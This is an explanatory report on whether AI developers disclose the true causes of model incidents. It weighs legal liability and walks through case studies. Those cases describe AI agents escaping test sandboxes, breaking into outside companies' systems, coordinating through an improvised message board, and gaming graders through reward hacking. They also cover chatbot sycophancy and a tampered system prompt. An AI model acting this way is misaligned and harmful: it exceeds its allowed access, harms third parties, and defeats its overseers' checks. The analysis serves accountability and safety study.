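# Whether AI developers will report the true causes of dangerous model behavior

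## What a root cause is and how stating it creates liability

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or could have, through behavior its developer did not intend. The developer usually knows more about the causes than anyone else because it holds the training records, test results, logs of the system's actions and messages its staff sent beforehand. Outsiders see only what the company publishes or what a court or regulator makes it hand over. Other developers need a truthful explanation to avoid the same failure, and regulators need one to judge whether a repair will work. But injured people can also use that explanation as evidence in a lawsuit, regulators can fine the company over it, and customers can leave because of it.

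Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical US industries and found few reporting systems that serve both safety learning and corporate accountability, because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. People who expect a fine for reporting a mistake have a reason to keep quiet. In AI, McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the fear of lawsuits for companies' failure to share incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI harms, and hoped companies would contribute to it, but eight years later they mostly have not. In McGregor's view, the "detailed, causal, and honest accounts" that would make AI safer are what plaintiffs' lawyers most want to find. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement, but it rests on real legal mechanics.

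### One incident, four explanations

Suppose a developer is testing a new version of an AI agent that it sells for office work on customers' computers. The tests run in a sandbox, a set of machines with no route to the internet. The agent escapes the sandbox, searches a clinic-booking company's server for material that would raise its test score, and corrupts the appointment records there. Hundreds of patients lose their bookings, and one suffers lasting harm because of delayed treatment. This hypothetical case has something in common with the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

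The developer could explain the event in four ways:

1. An engineer misconfigured the test environment and left a network connection open.
2. Nobody had installed a monitor that would have halted the agent once it left the sandbox.
3. Training had rewarded the behavior. The developer scored earlier versions on whether they passed tests and never checked how, so the model learned to hunt for shortcuts. Researchers call this reward hacking: earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend.
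4. Managers overrode a warning. Five weeks earlier a researcher had described the same behavior in a memo and asked for a delay, and two managers refused because of the release date.

All four explanations are true, but each implies a different fix. A root cause is a condition that produced the failure and whose removal would prevent it from happening again. The open connection is not a root cause, because it was only the last thing to go wrong before the harm, and an agent that looks for shortcuts may well find another opening. The missing monitor is a contributing condition. A monitor would have limited the damage and might catch the next attempt, but it would not stop the model from trying. The training is a root cause. On a longer view, so is the overridden warning, because managers who set aside one memo to meet a release date can do the same with a later memo about a different fault.

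An incident can have several root causes, and engineers disagree in good faith about how far back to trace them. A developer can therefore publish an accurate account of the open connection and still leave readers with the wrong idea of what needs repair. The training fault existed before the escape and would have existed without it. Wei and Heim call such a condition a hazard, and they call an event that could have caused harm but did not a near miss. If the booking company's server had rejected the agent's changes, the same root cause would have produced a near miss, and no patient would have had reason to sue.

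### What each explanation adds to a lawsuit

Most American claims over accidents rest on negligence. The plaintiff has to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the developer failed to take reasonable care against it (a breach), and that this failure caused the injury. The open connection may prove a breach, though a modest one, since it was one engineer's slip. Whether the missing monitor is a breach is open to dispute, and the developer can't settle the question just by showing that no other developer runs one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to a 1932 case over a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, yet the court found a breach, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. The developer can hardly argue that the escape was unforeseeable, because a member of its own staff had already described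 it in the memo.

In a product liability case, the plaintiff must show a defect in the design, manufacture or warnings of the product sold. A training method that rewards shortcuts arguably creates such a defect, while a badly configured test environment does not affect anything a customer bought. In the invented case, the version already on sale came out of similar training, so an explanation of one night at one booking company becomes useful to every customer whose agent has misbehaved. This is probably where candor adds most to the developer's legal risk. Courts are still working out how far product law applies to software. McGregor cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with plaintiffs in roughly two thousand other suits waiting for the result.

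Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond compensation to punish the defendant. States word the standard differently, but it usually depends on whether the defendant knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. Unlike the open connection, the overridden warning is strong evidence of this. One case can also provide evidence of knowledge in a later one. In *West v. Bell Helicopter Textron, Inc* (2013), a suit over a helicopter crash, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire observed that other lawsuits alleging a defect can show that a manufacturer had notice of it. A developer's published admission would presumably be clearer evidence of notice.

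Finally, consumer law forbids misleading claims to customers. If the developer advertised an agent that "stays within its instructions" while managers had the memo, an honest account of the warning is evidence that the advertisement was misleading. Consumer law can also punish a false, reassuring explanation after the incident, which may itself be a deceptive claim.

A true cause is a damaging cause when admitting it raises the developer's expected legal or commercial losses. The increase in legal losses depends partly on the liability rule. Suppose the patients' losses come to $10 million, and a jury would find negligence with probability 0.3 if it never learned of the memo and 0.9 if it did. Admitting the overridden warning costs the company an expected (0.9 − 0.3) × $10 million, or $6 million. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused whether or not it took care, so the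 probability might be 0.9 either way, and the admission would add nothing to the expected compensation.

Strict liability removes only part of a developer's motive to conceal. The plaintiff still has to prove that the system caused the harm and, in a product case, that it had a defect, so the developer still has a reason to deny both. Many US states also judge a design by whether the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. Punitive damages and lost customers depend on fault under both strict liability and negligence.

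### How an internal analysis reaches a plaintiff

Before a US civil trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. This stage, called discovery, covers any relevant material that is proportionate to the case and not privileged. An engineering team's write-up of an incident is an obvious document to request, and companies have two main ways to protect it from disclosure.

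Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to employees' communications with their company's lawyers and held that it protects those communications but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff can therefore ask the engineer whether the connection was open, but not what the engineer told counsel about it. Litigants still misunderstand this distinction. *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (McGuireWoods, 2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who relied on the Court's statement about facts to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint.

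Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege in one respect, because an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing substantial need and no other practical way to get the equivalent. Notes that reveal a lawyer's own thinking get more protection. Neither work-product protection nor privilege covers the researcher's memo, because nobody wrote it for a lawyer or in anticipation of litigation.

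When customers suing the bank Capital One asked for a report on a data breach it had confirmed in July 2019, the bank refused, claiming the report was protected as work product. Since 2015 it had had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to such events and report on them. Days after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and a new agreement put Mandiant under the lawyers' direction, for the same services and on the same payment terms. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm in September. Copies then went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an outside accountant.

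In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach. Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order on June 25 in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. The test was whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and whether Mandiant would have written much the same report without the prospect of litigation. Nobody disputed the first point. The bank lost on the second because its contracts with Mandiant before and after the breach were virtually identical, and the first payments came from a retainer that the bank had classed as a "business critical" expense. The court also took the report's wide circulation as a sign that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons.

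Capital One had argued that a report for lawyers would deal with causation as it bears on legal liability. Trenga was unpersuaded, since questions of causation rested on the same facts that Mandiant already had a contract to investigate. The bank also pointed to a separate report by its own security staff, which Trenga found relatively short and "somewhat conclusory." And when it complained that the order would drive companies to drop their standing investigators or hire unfamiliar ones, the reply was that they could use different vendors, different scopes of work or different teams. Company lawyers could fairly take that as a set of instructions. (The customers received the report under a protective order, so even this defeat did not amount to publication.)

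One district court's ruling does not settle the question nationally, and a company whose lawyers direct its investigation can protect much more of it from disclosure. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran two internal investigations after federal prosecutors tied it to a bribery scheme. Shareholders filed a class action accusing the company of defrauding investors and demanded the investigation materials in discovery. In *In re FirstEnergy Corporation* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine both protected the documents. The court later declined to reconsider, according to *Sixth Circuit Grants Extraordinary Relief in FirstEnergy Discovery Dispute* (National Law Review, 2026).

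An AI developer's root cause analysis is most useful for safety when engineers write it routinely and share it widely, but Capital One lost legal protection for its analysis for those same reasons. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have in-house counsel turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That may well make the products safer, but it would also leave the written account of causes with the legal department.

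### Why the law shields repairs more than reasons

A document produced in discovery may still be inadmissible at trial. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. They may use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes the point, showing that a precaution was feasible. The idea goes back to an English railway case of 1869, in which the court refused to infer past foolishness merely "because the world gets wiser as it gets older." The modern justification is that people are more likely to make repairs if a jury cannot treat those repairs as evidence of fault.

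The developer in the invented case can therefore close the connection, add a monitor and retrain the model without handing the plaintiff an admission. Its analysis of why it had to make those changes is less protected. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled on a "Root Cause Investigation Report" that a company had written two days after a rail-yard accident. The court required seven corrective actions to be removed before the jury could see the report, but held that Rule 407 did not bar the rest, including the company's view of the cause. The reasoning is that an investigation does not make an accident less likely until it leads to changes.

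In *Rigsbee v. City & County of Honolulu* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii applied the same distinction to a fire department's report on a firefighter who died in ocean rescue training. The court admitted the report's findings and analysis but excluded its recommendations.

Other courts disagree. In 1988 the highest court of Massachusetts excluded a transit authority's opinion that its bus driver could have prevented an accident, reasoning that a company will not investigate if it fears its own investigation. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts's *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) still lists that extension of the rule, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas has excluded a post-accident investigation under the federal version. Hanlon and Mirra (2006) prefer the Massachusetts view in *Driver Discipline*, an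 article for lawyers who defend trucking companies. Although that view favors their readers' clients, they have a point. A company has to investigate before it can make a sensible repair, and a rule that protects only the repair lets the investigation be used against the company.

The Texas Rules of Evidence, in *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, make a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible to prove that defect, so a frank letter to customers about the training fault could become a trial exhibit. Federal Rule 407 does not cover measures that predate the accident. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire held that it does not exclude evidence of upgrades a manufacturer was already considering when a helicopter crashed, though other grounds for exclusion might apply. The researcher's memo falls outside the rule for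 this reason as well. Congress has given much stronger protection to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, which by statute cannot be used in damages suits.

### Misreporting and honest error

Misreporting means giving a false, incomplete, delayed or knowingly unexamined account of a cause. The developer in the invented case could do it in five ways:

- It stays silent, either about the whole escape or about why it happened.
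- It delays, and explains the training fault only after the new version has gone on sale.
- It picks a milder label, such as "unexpected network activity" for an intrusion into another company's server.
- It puts a cheaper cause in place of the true one, blaming the open connection when its own staff have traced the behavior to training.
- It chooses not to investigate the training at all, so that there is no analysis for a plaintiff to demand.

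The last of these is the hardest to detect, because the company can truthfully deny knowing the cause. It has precedents outside AI. Kierans and colleagues cite Juraku and Sugawara, who found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster, even though procedures were formally correct.

Whether a wrong explanation counts as misreporting depends on what evidence the company had when it gave the explanation and while it let the explanation stand. The company misreported if the people responsible knew the explanation was false or materially incomplete, had evidence that it was, or had deliberately avoided finding out. It made an honest early mistake if the explanation fit what those people had reason to believe and they corrected it promptly once the evidence changed.

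Suppose that on the second day, when its investigators have read only the network logs, the developer blames the open connection. That is an honest error. On the twentieth day, the investigators trace the behavior to training. If the company leaves the old explanation on its website after that, it is misreporting the cause. But if one of the managers who overrode the warning approved the original statement, it was misreporting from the start, even if the press officer who drafted it believed it. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know who had read what, and when, and much of that evidence may be in interview notes and drafts that the company's lawyers can withhold.

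## How AI developers have explained their models' failures

OpenAI explained the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face four times in five weeks, and the causes it gave changed. Other developers have published shorter explanations, some for attacks on outside companies and one for a chatbot's frequent mentions of goblins. These cases give early evidence on whether developers say less about a cause when admitting it would do them more harm.

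### OpenAI's first account

OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face published the first public account on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system whose owner the company did not yet know.

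Five days later OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents were its own. It described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym." It said they had escaped the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with program packages. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It called these findings preliminary and promised more.

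This account explained little about the cause. The software flaw played the same role as the open connection in the invented clinic case, and the missing safeguards contributed. "Hyperfocused" describes what the models did but not why they did it. OpenAI added that the incident pointed to a need for better alignment and better monitoring of internal tests, but it did not say what had been wrong with either.

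On July 28 OpenAI said that the package software was Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog, and that what it had called a "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never meant to release. On August 5, at the security conference Black Hat, OpenAI staff traced the trouble to training in May, according to Fortune (2026). They said the company had given models tasks that should have been impossible inside the test environment, and the agents had begun leaving one another notes on a shared server. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) drew on the same talk to report an earlier intrusion into the infrastructure behind OpenAI's own security tests.

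### What the August report added

On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report that made training a central part of its explanation. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely in future, however the model earned the score. OpenAI found that one agent, told to recreate a software library it could not see, had obtained the original and copied it. Training rewarded the copying and so reinforced it. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp on a practice site that offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine instead, and training rewarded that too.

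To find out how common this was, OpenAI reviewed its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act, across millions of attempts. Cheating rose during the training runs that contributed to the incident, and probing of the surrounding infrastructure rose in the run where OpenAI measured it. These increases are consistent with the rewards having contributed, but they don't show that the same model would have behaved well without those rewards. OpenAI's blog post accompanying the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that this reinforcement "may have contributed."

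The test made things worse. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The models rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work on a task, the more likely they were to join the board.

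The report also contained a history of warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
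- On July 5, after the agents' traffic had knocked Artifactory offline, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported a flaw to JFrog and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. If so, the people who decided to restart the tests never learned what the on-call staff had seen a week earlier.

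The account of the agents' aim also changed. In July OpenAI said that they went to Hugging Face for test solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that examined the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents could already produce a flag for any task and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI largely agreed in its blog post of August 26, saying that most agents already had the flag and kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had got it. The grader did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. The technical report published the same day still describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online." The difference affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers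 better would do little to stop a model that already has the answer and is trying to trick the grader.

| | July 21 | August 26 | Did OpenAI have the information on July 21? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked | "Hyperfocused" on the test | Training had rewarded cheating and probing, and many tasks had never been solved | It had the test results. The training finding came from a later review |
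| How they got out | An unknown software flaw | Several unknown flaws, in a server that agents had already taken over once | Yes, the earlier takeover was in its incident records |
| Missing safeguards | Switched off for the test | The company's existing monitors of model reasoning also did not cover these tests | Very probably |
| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | Late May, June 27 and July 5 | Yes, though perhaps not the people who approved the post |
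| Detection | By OpenAI's security team, "internally" | An alert on July 19 about a separate intrusion, linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | Yes |

### Honest gaps and harder ones

OpenAI's July post came two days after the alert that started its investigation. That was too little time to review millions of training records, so OpenAI probably left training out of the post because it did not yet know whether training had contributed. OpenAI did know that models hack rewards. It has studied the problem for a decade and describes it as present in every current frontier model. But it could not conclude from this alone that reward hacking had caused this attack.

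OpenAI's omission of the earlier warnings is harder to excuse, because the June 27 response and the July 5 incident were already on record inside the company. Its July 21 post called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention that agents had taken over a server inside it less than a month before. Readers would have assumed the escape was the first sign of trouble, an impression OpenAI corrected at Black Hat fifteen days later. Whether this was misreporting depends on whether the people who approved the post knew about the earlier events, and OpenAI has not said who approved it.

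An unfinished investigation can't explain what OpenAI said in July about detection. After describing how its models broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally," though it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's side. According to the August report, OpenAI's alert came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had peaked. It concerned agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had read Hugging Face's announcement by July 17 and contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among their files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

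So the July sentence was true of the alert, but it left readers thinking that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself. It described the previous two days. In a Reuters story that Fox Business ran as *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, two people said OpenAI realized its role only after Hugging Face's announcement, when the FBI already knew of the attack. A spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were, according to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian. OpenAI's own August timeline agrees with Reuters on the main point, that the company learned of its role after July 16.

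Even in August, OpenAI chose its emphasis carefully. It gave the June 27 decision one sentence in the body of the technical report, without explaining the advice or identifying who reviewed it. The decision is missing from the chronology at the end of the report and from the sixteen-step timeline in the blog post. OpenAI wrote in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but in the blog post that they "should have," which a plaintiff arguing breach would much rather quote. Forlini noticed that OpenAI also left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents.

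OpenAI also changed its explanation of its repairs. On August 18, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). In its report eight days later, it prefaced one change after another with what the incident had "demonstrated" or "reinforced."

### California's complaint

On November 16 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and misled customers and the public about its safeguards. The state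 alleges that the underlying cause was an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which goes further back than any cause OpenAI has named.

The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. On July 28, OpenAI had told the public of "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials, and said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. These statements can all be true, since a loss of control need not involve stolen credentials or reach anyone outside the company, but few readers of the July update would have expected more than 80 incidents. The state further alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public material,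 "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in a statement to CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). It pointed to its technical report, the separate independent report and its notices to affected organizations. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

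The state and OpenAI agree on many of the events but dispute whether anyone should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI called it "an outlier scenario" produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." This explanation of the cause would also help a defendant where liability depends on foreseeability. It fits poorly with OpenAI's own statement that reward hacking is a long-standing problem found in all frontier models. That statement makes OpenAI look less unusual, but it also makes the fault look more foreseeable.

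The suit gives other developers a reason to hesitate before publishing their models' failures. Its allegation about missed signs closely matches what OpenAI itself published in August, and the company got no visible credit for publishing it.

### Two companies, one testing firm

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that in six of those runs Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organizations. None of the three had contacted Anthropic about it, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. This is the clearest case of a developer volunteering that an incident had happened, because Anthropic had a fair chance of never being found out if it had kept quiet.

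Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The harness is the software that connects a model to its test. The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic also published facts that weighed against its judgment, including that Opus 4.7 recognized that it was inside a real company's systems in all four of the runs concerned and continued.

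A month later, Anthropic revised its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that operational problems alone did not explain the incidents, and it names two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its target is real. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also hypothesized that flawed training tasks, which a model could pass by cheating or could not pass honestly, were partly responsible. In some cases, its automated monitors had flagged such tasks, but human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the flags.

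Anthropic tested the hypothesis by deliberately training a model on 80 real training tasks that invited cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that such training can produce this kind of behavior, but not that it did so in the July incidents. Anthropic said its assessment was still under way.

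As with OpenAI, some of the relevant facts predated the first explanation. Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks in April and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks, but it didn't mention this until August, after leaving it out of the July post. Perhaps nobody had connected those problems to the failure under investigation by July 30, when the investigation was a week old. Outsiders can't tell whether that was the case or whether Anthropic had made the connection and waited to report it.

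On August 5, Meta disclosed a similar incident, in which its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company during a security test. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had also changed that company's internal systems. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Meta attributed the incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular," the same contractor Anthropic had been working with. Anthropic, by contrast, had written that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

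Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would issue "a full retrospective." Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns about matters the contractor's error could not explain, including how Meta had decided to run the model with reduced safeguards and why the company had not detected the activity as it happened.

### Grok's unauthorized modification

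In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters for more than a day and then posted an explanation. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It also said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised new checks.

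xAI's explanation gave the exact time of the modification but didn't identify who made it. Gizmodo called it "a real mystery who tinkered with Grok." The modification was also the last event before the failure, like the open connection in the clinic case. The condition worth removing was that somebody could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without review. xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out, so an earlier round of repairs had probably failed to remove that condition.

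Grok failed again in July. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), a data ethics teacher suggested that changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content, and xAI removed a directive. The two failures may have had different causes, so the May explanation could still be true. But a check against unauthorized edits would not stop a bad instruction that the company had approved.

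### Flattery and goblins

OpenAI had published two earlier post-mortems about the effects of training rewards. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in the user forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Three days later it published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check.

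OpenAI also disclosed that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. It launched anyway because its measurements looked good and trial users liked the update, and it wrote that "this was the wrong call." The warning was a milder version of the overridden memo in the clinic case, since the testers had only a vague unease and no specific hazard to report. Still, the company published it within a week. The admission may have seemed less risky then than it does now. Smalley notes that OpenAI faces several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes.

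The second post-mortem, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), gives the most complete causal account in this group, though the behavior it explains was harmless. OpenAI's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175 percent after one model launched. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI audited the reward designed to encourage that personality and found that it favored answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused its models' own output as training material.

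OpenAI risked little by being thorough, because no one had been hurt and no manager had ignored a warning. Even so, it had some prompting. According to Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained* (2026), the explanation appeared a day after people noticed that the company had ordered its coding agent not to talk about goblins. Tracing a cause can also take a while. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November, and it began training another model before it had found the reason.

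### Does candor fall as the cost rises?

At the extremes, developers seem to explain a failure less fully when it is more damaging. The goblin post gives a full chain of causes with figures at each step, while xAI's explanation of a political scandal gave a time of day and blamed someone it did not name. The pattern doesn't hold for the cases in between. The August report on Hugging Face is far more damaging than the goblin post but also much longer, and the sycophancy post contains an admission that a defense lawyer would probably have removed.

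OpenAI and Anthropic explain at length how training went wrong but say little about the people who made the decisions. OpenAI devoted pages to reward hacking and one sentence to what happened on June 27. Anthropic described its experiment in detail and its reviewers' mistakes in a line or two. Fear of liability could explain this brevity, since plaintiffs most need evidence of human decisions to prove what a company knew. An equally good explanation is that engineers were writing for other engineers, in a field that customarily avoids blaming individuals in post-mortems.

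Six incidents at four companies cannot show whether developers will report the true causes of dangerous model behavior, and a few more of the same kind would not help much. The sample includes only incidents that became public. If Anthropic had said nothing about its three break-ins, they would not be in the sample, and its silence could not be counted against it. How much a true explanation would hurt a company is also correlated with other factors that affect what it says, such as which company it is, how long it has had to investigate and whether a victim already holds part of the evidence. Investigations can also be expensive. Experts told Fortune that the computing power alone for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and few companies would spend that on a less serious incident.

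The measurement is circular because it depends on what developers disclose. Outsiders know that OpenAI's training was a damaging cause because OpenAI told them. If Meta or xAI has left out an equally damaging cause, its case looks less damaging than it is, and its short statements look adequate.

In the sycophancy, Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the developer first gave a cause that was simple or close to the event, and later pointed to training or to a warning that people had set aside. The later explanation took three days in the sycophancy case and about a month in each of the others. Investigators naturally learn what made a failure possible before they learn why the model behaved as it did, but a company worried about liability would publish in the same order. To tell which happened, one would need the dates on which staff reached each conclusion.

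### Two readings of the August report

The timing of OpenAI's report supports a charitable reading, because a company intent on limiting its liability could have reported only the software flaw. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), fifteen state attorneys general ordered the company on August 4 to keep its records and said that it might have broken the law. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. Two days later OpenAI published the report, in which it said that its training had rewarded the behavior, that its staff had seen early signs, and that a monitoring system like its current one would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

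On a skeptical reading, OpenAI admitted what others would have found anyway. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI could not realistically deny the attack. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research had spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and their report came out on the same day as the company's. OpenAI had also promised a technical report by July 29, before the states wrote, so abandoning it in August would have looked very bad.

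The skeptical reading works well for the message board and the agents' motives, which the outside investigators could see. It works less well for the training. As Redwood Research explains, nearly all the data the investigators analyzed came from July 7 to 13, and the events of May and June were outside the agreed scope. The investigators therefore could not have exposed the training runs or the June 27 decision. OpenAI's own staff had talked about the May training at Black Hat, and on August 8 Willison (2026), an outside programmer, guessed from that talk that training was the key to explaining the whole affair. But his guess was much weaker evidence than the records OpenAI itself supplied, which showed that cheating had risen and that rewards had reinforced it. Those records are the best evidence in the report's favor.

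The states could have found out about the June 27 decision, since their order to keep records covered anything related to the intrusion. California may also have been pressing early, because its attorney general has said that his office was "engaged with this incident since the start," according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It would have been reckless to leave the decision out of a report that OpenAI had said it would share with the authorities, which may explain why the report mentions it, and why it does so in only one sentence.

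OpenAI also presented the training fault in the form least harmful to its business. It stressed that the model mainly responsible was a research model never intended for sale, and that its commercial settings cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in tests. Both points are relevant to safety, but they also help to separate the fault from the products customers have bought, which are the ones they could bring a defect claim over. The separation isn't complete, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity by Redwood Research's estimate.

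On balance, OpenAI's report seems candid about training, though under pressure, and only reluctantly candid about people. A firmer judgment would require the internal record of who knew what in June and July. The report says that the outside experts who worked on the company's response, including CrowdStrike, were retained to assist counsel, so OpenAI may be able to withhold much of that record, as FirstEnergy did.

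## Four views on what would make developers honest

A developer that has traced an incident to a damaging cause can report it, or it can publish a milder account and hope the truth doesn't get out. Outsiders often can't tell which they are reading, but they can ask which would have been more in the company's interest, and what would have to change for honesty to be the better option. Economists, lawyers and AI policy researchers have given four main answers, and simple algebra shows where they disagree.

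### When the honest report costs less

Let H be what an honest report costs the developer in damages, fines and lost business. Let B be the cost of a false report that blames a milder cause and that everybody believes. B is rarely zero, because the harm still happened and somebody may sue over the milder cause. Let p be the chance that the true cause comes out despite the false report. If it does, the developer pays H plus a penalty F for having misled people. F could include a fine for the false statement, a larger punitive award, and the loss of customers who would have forgiven the fault if the developer had been honest about it.

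The honest report costs H for certain. The false one costs B with probability 1 − p, and H + F with probability p. A developer that cares only about expected cost will be honest when

H ≤ (1 − p)B + p(H + F)

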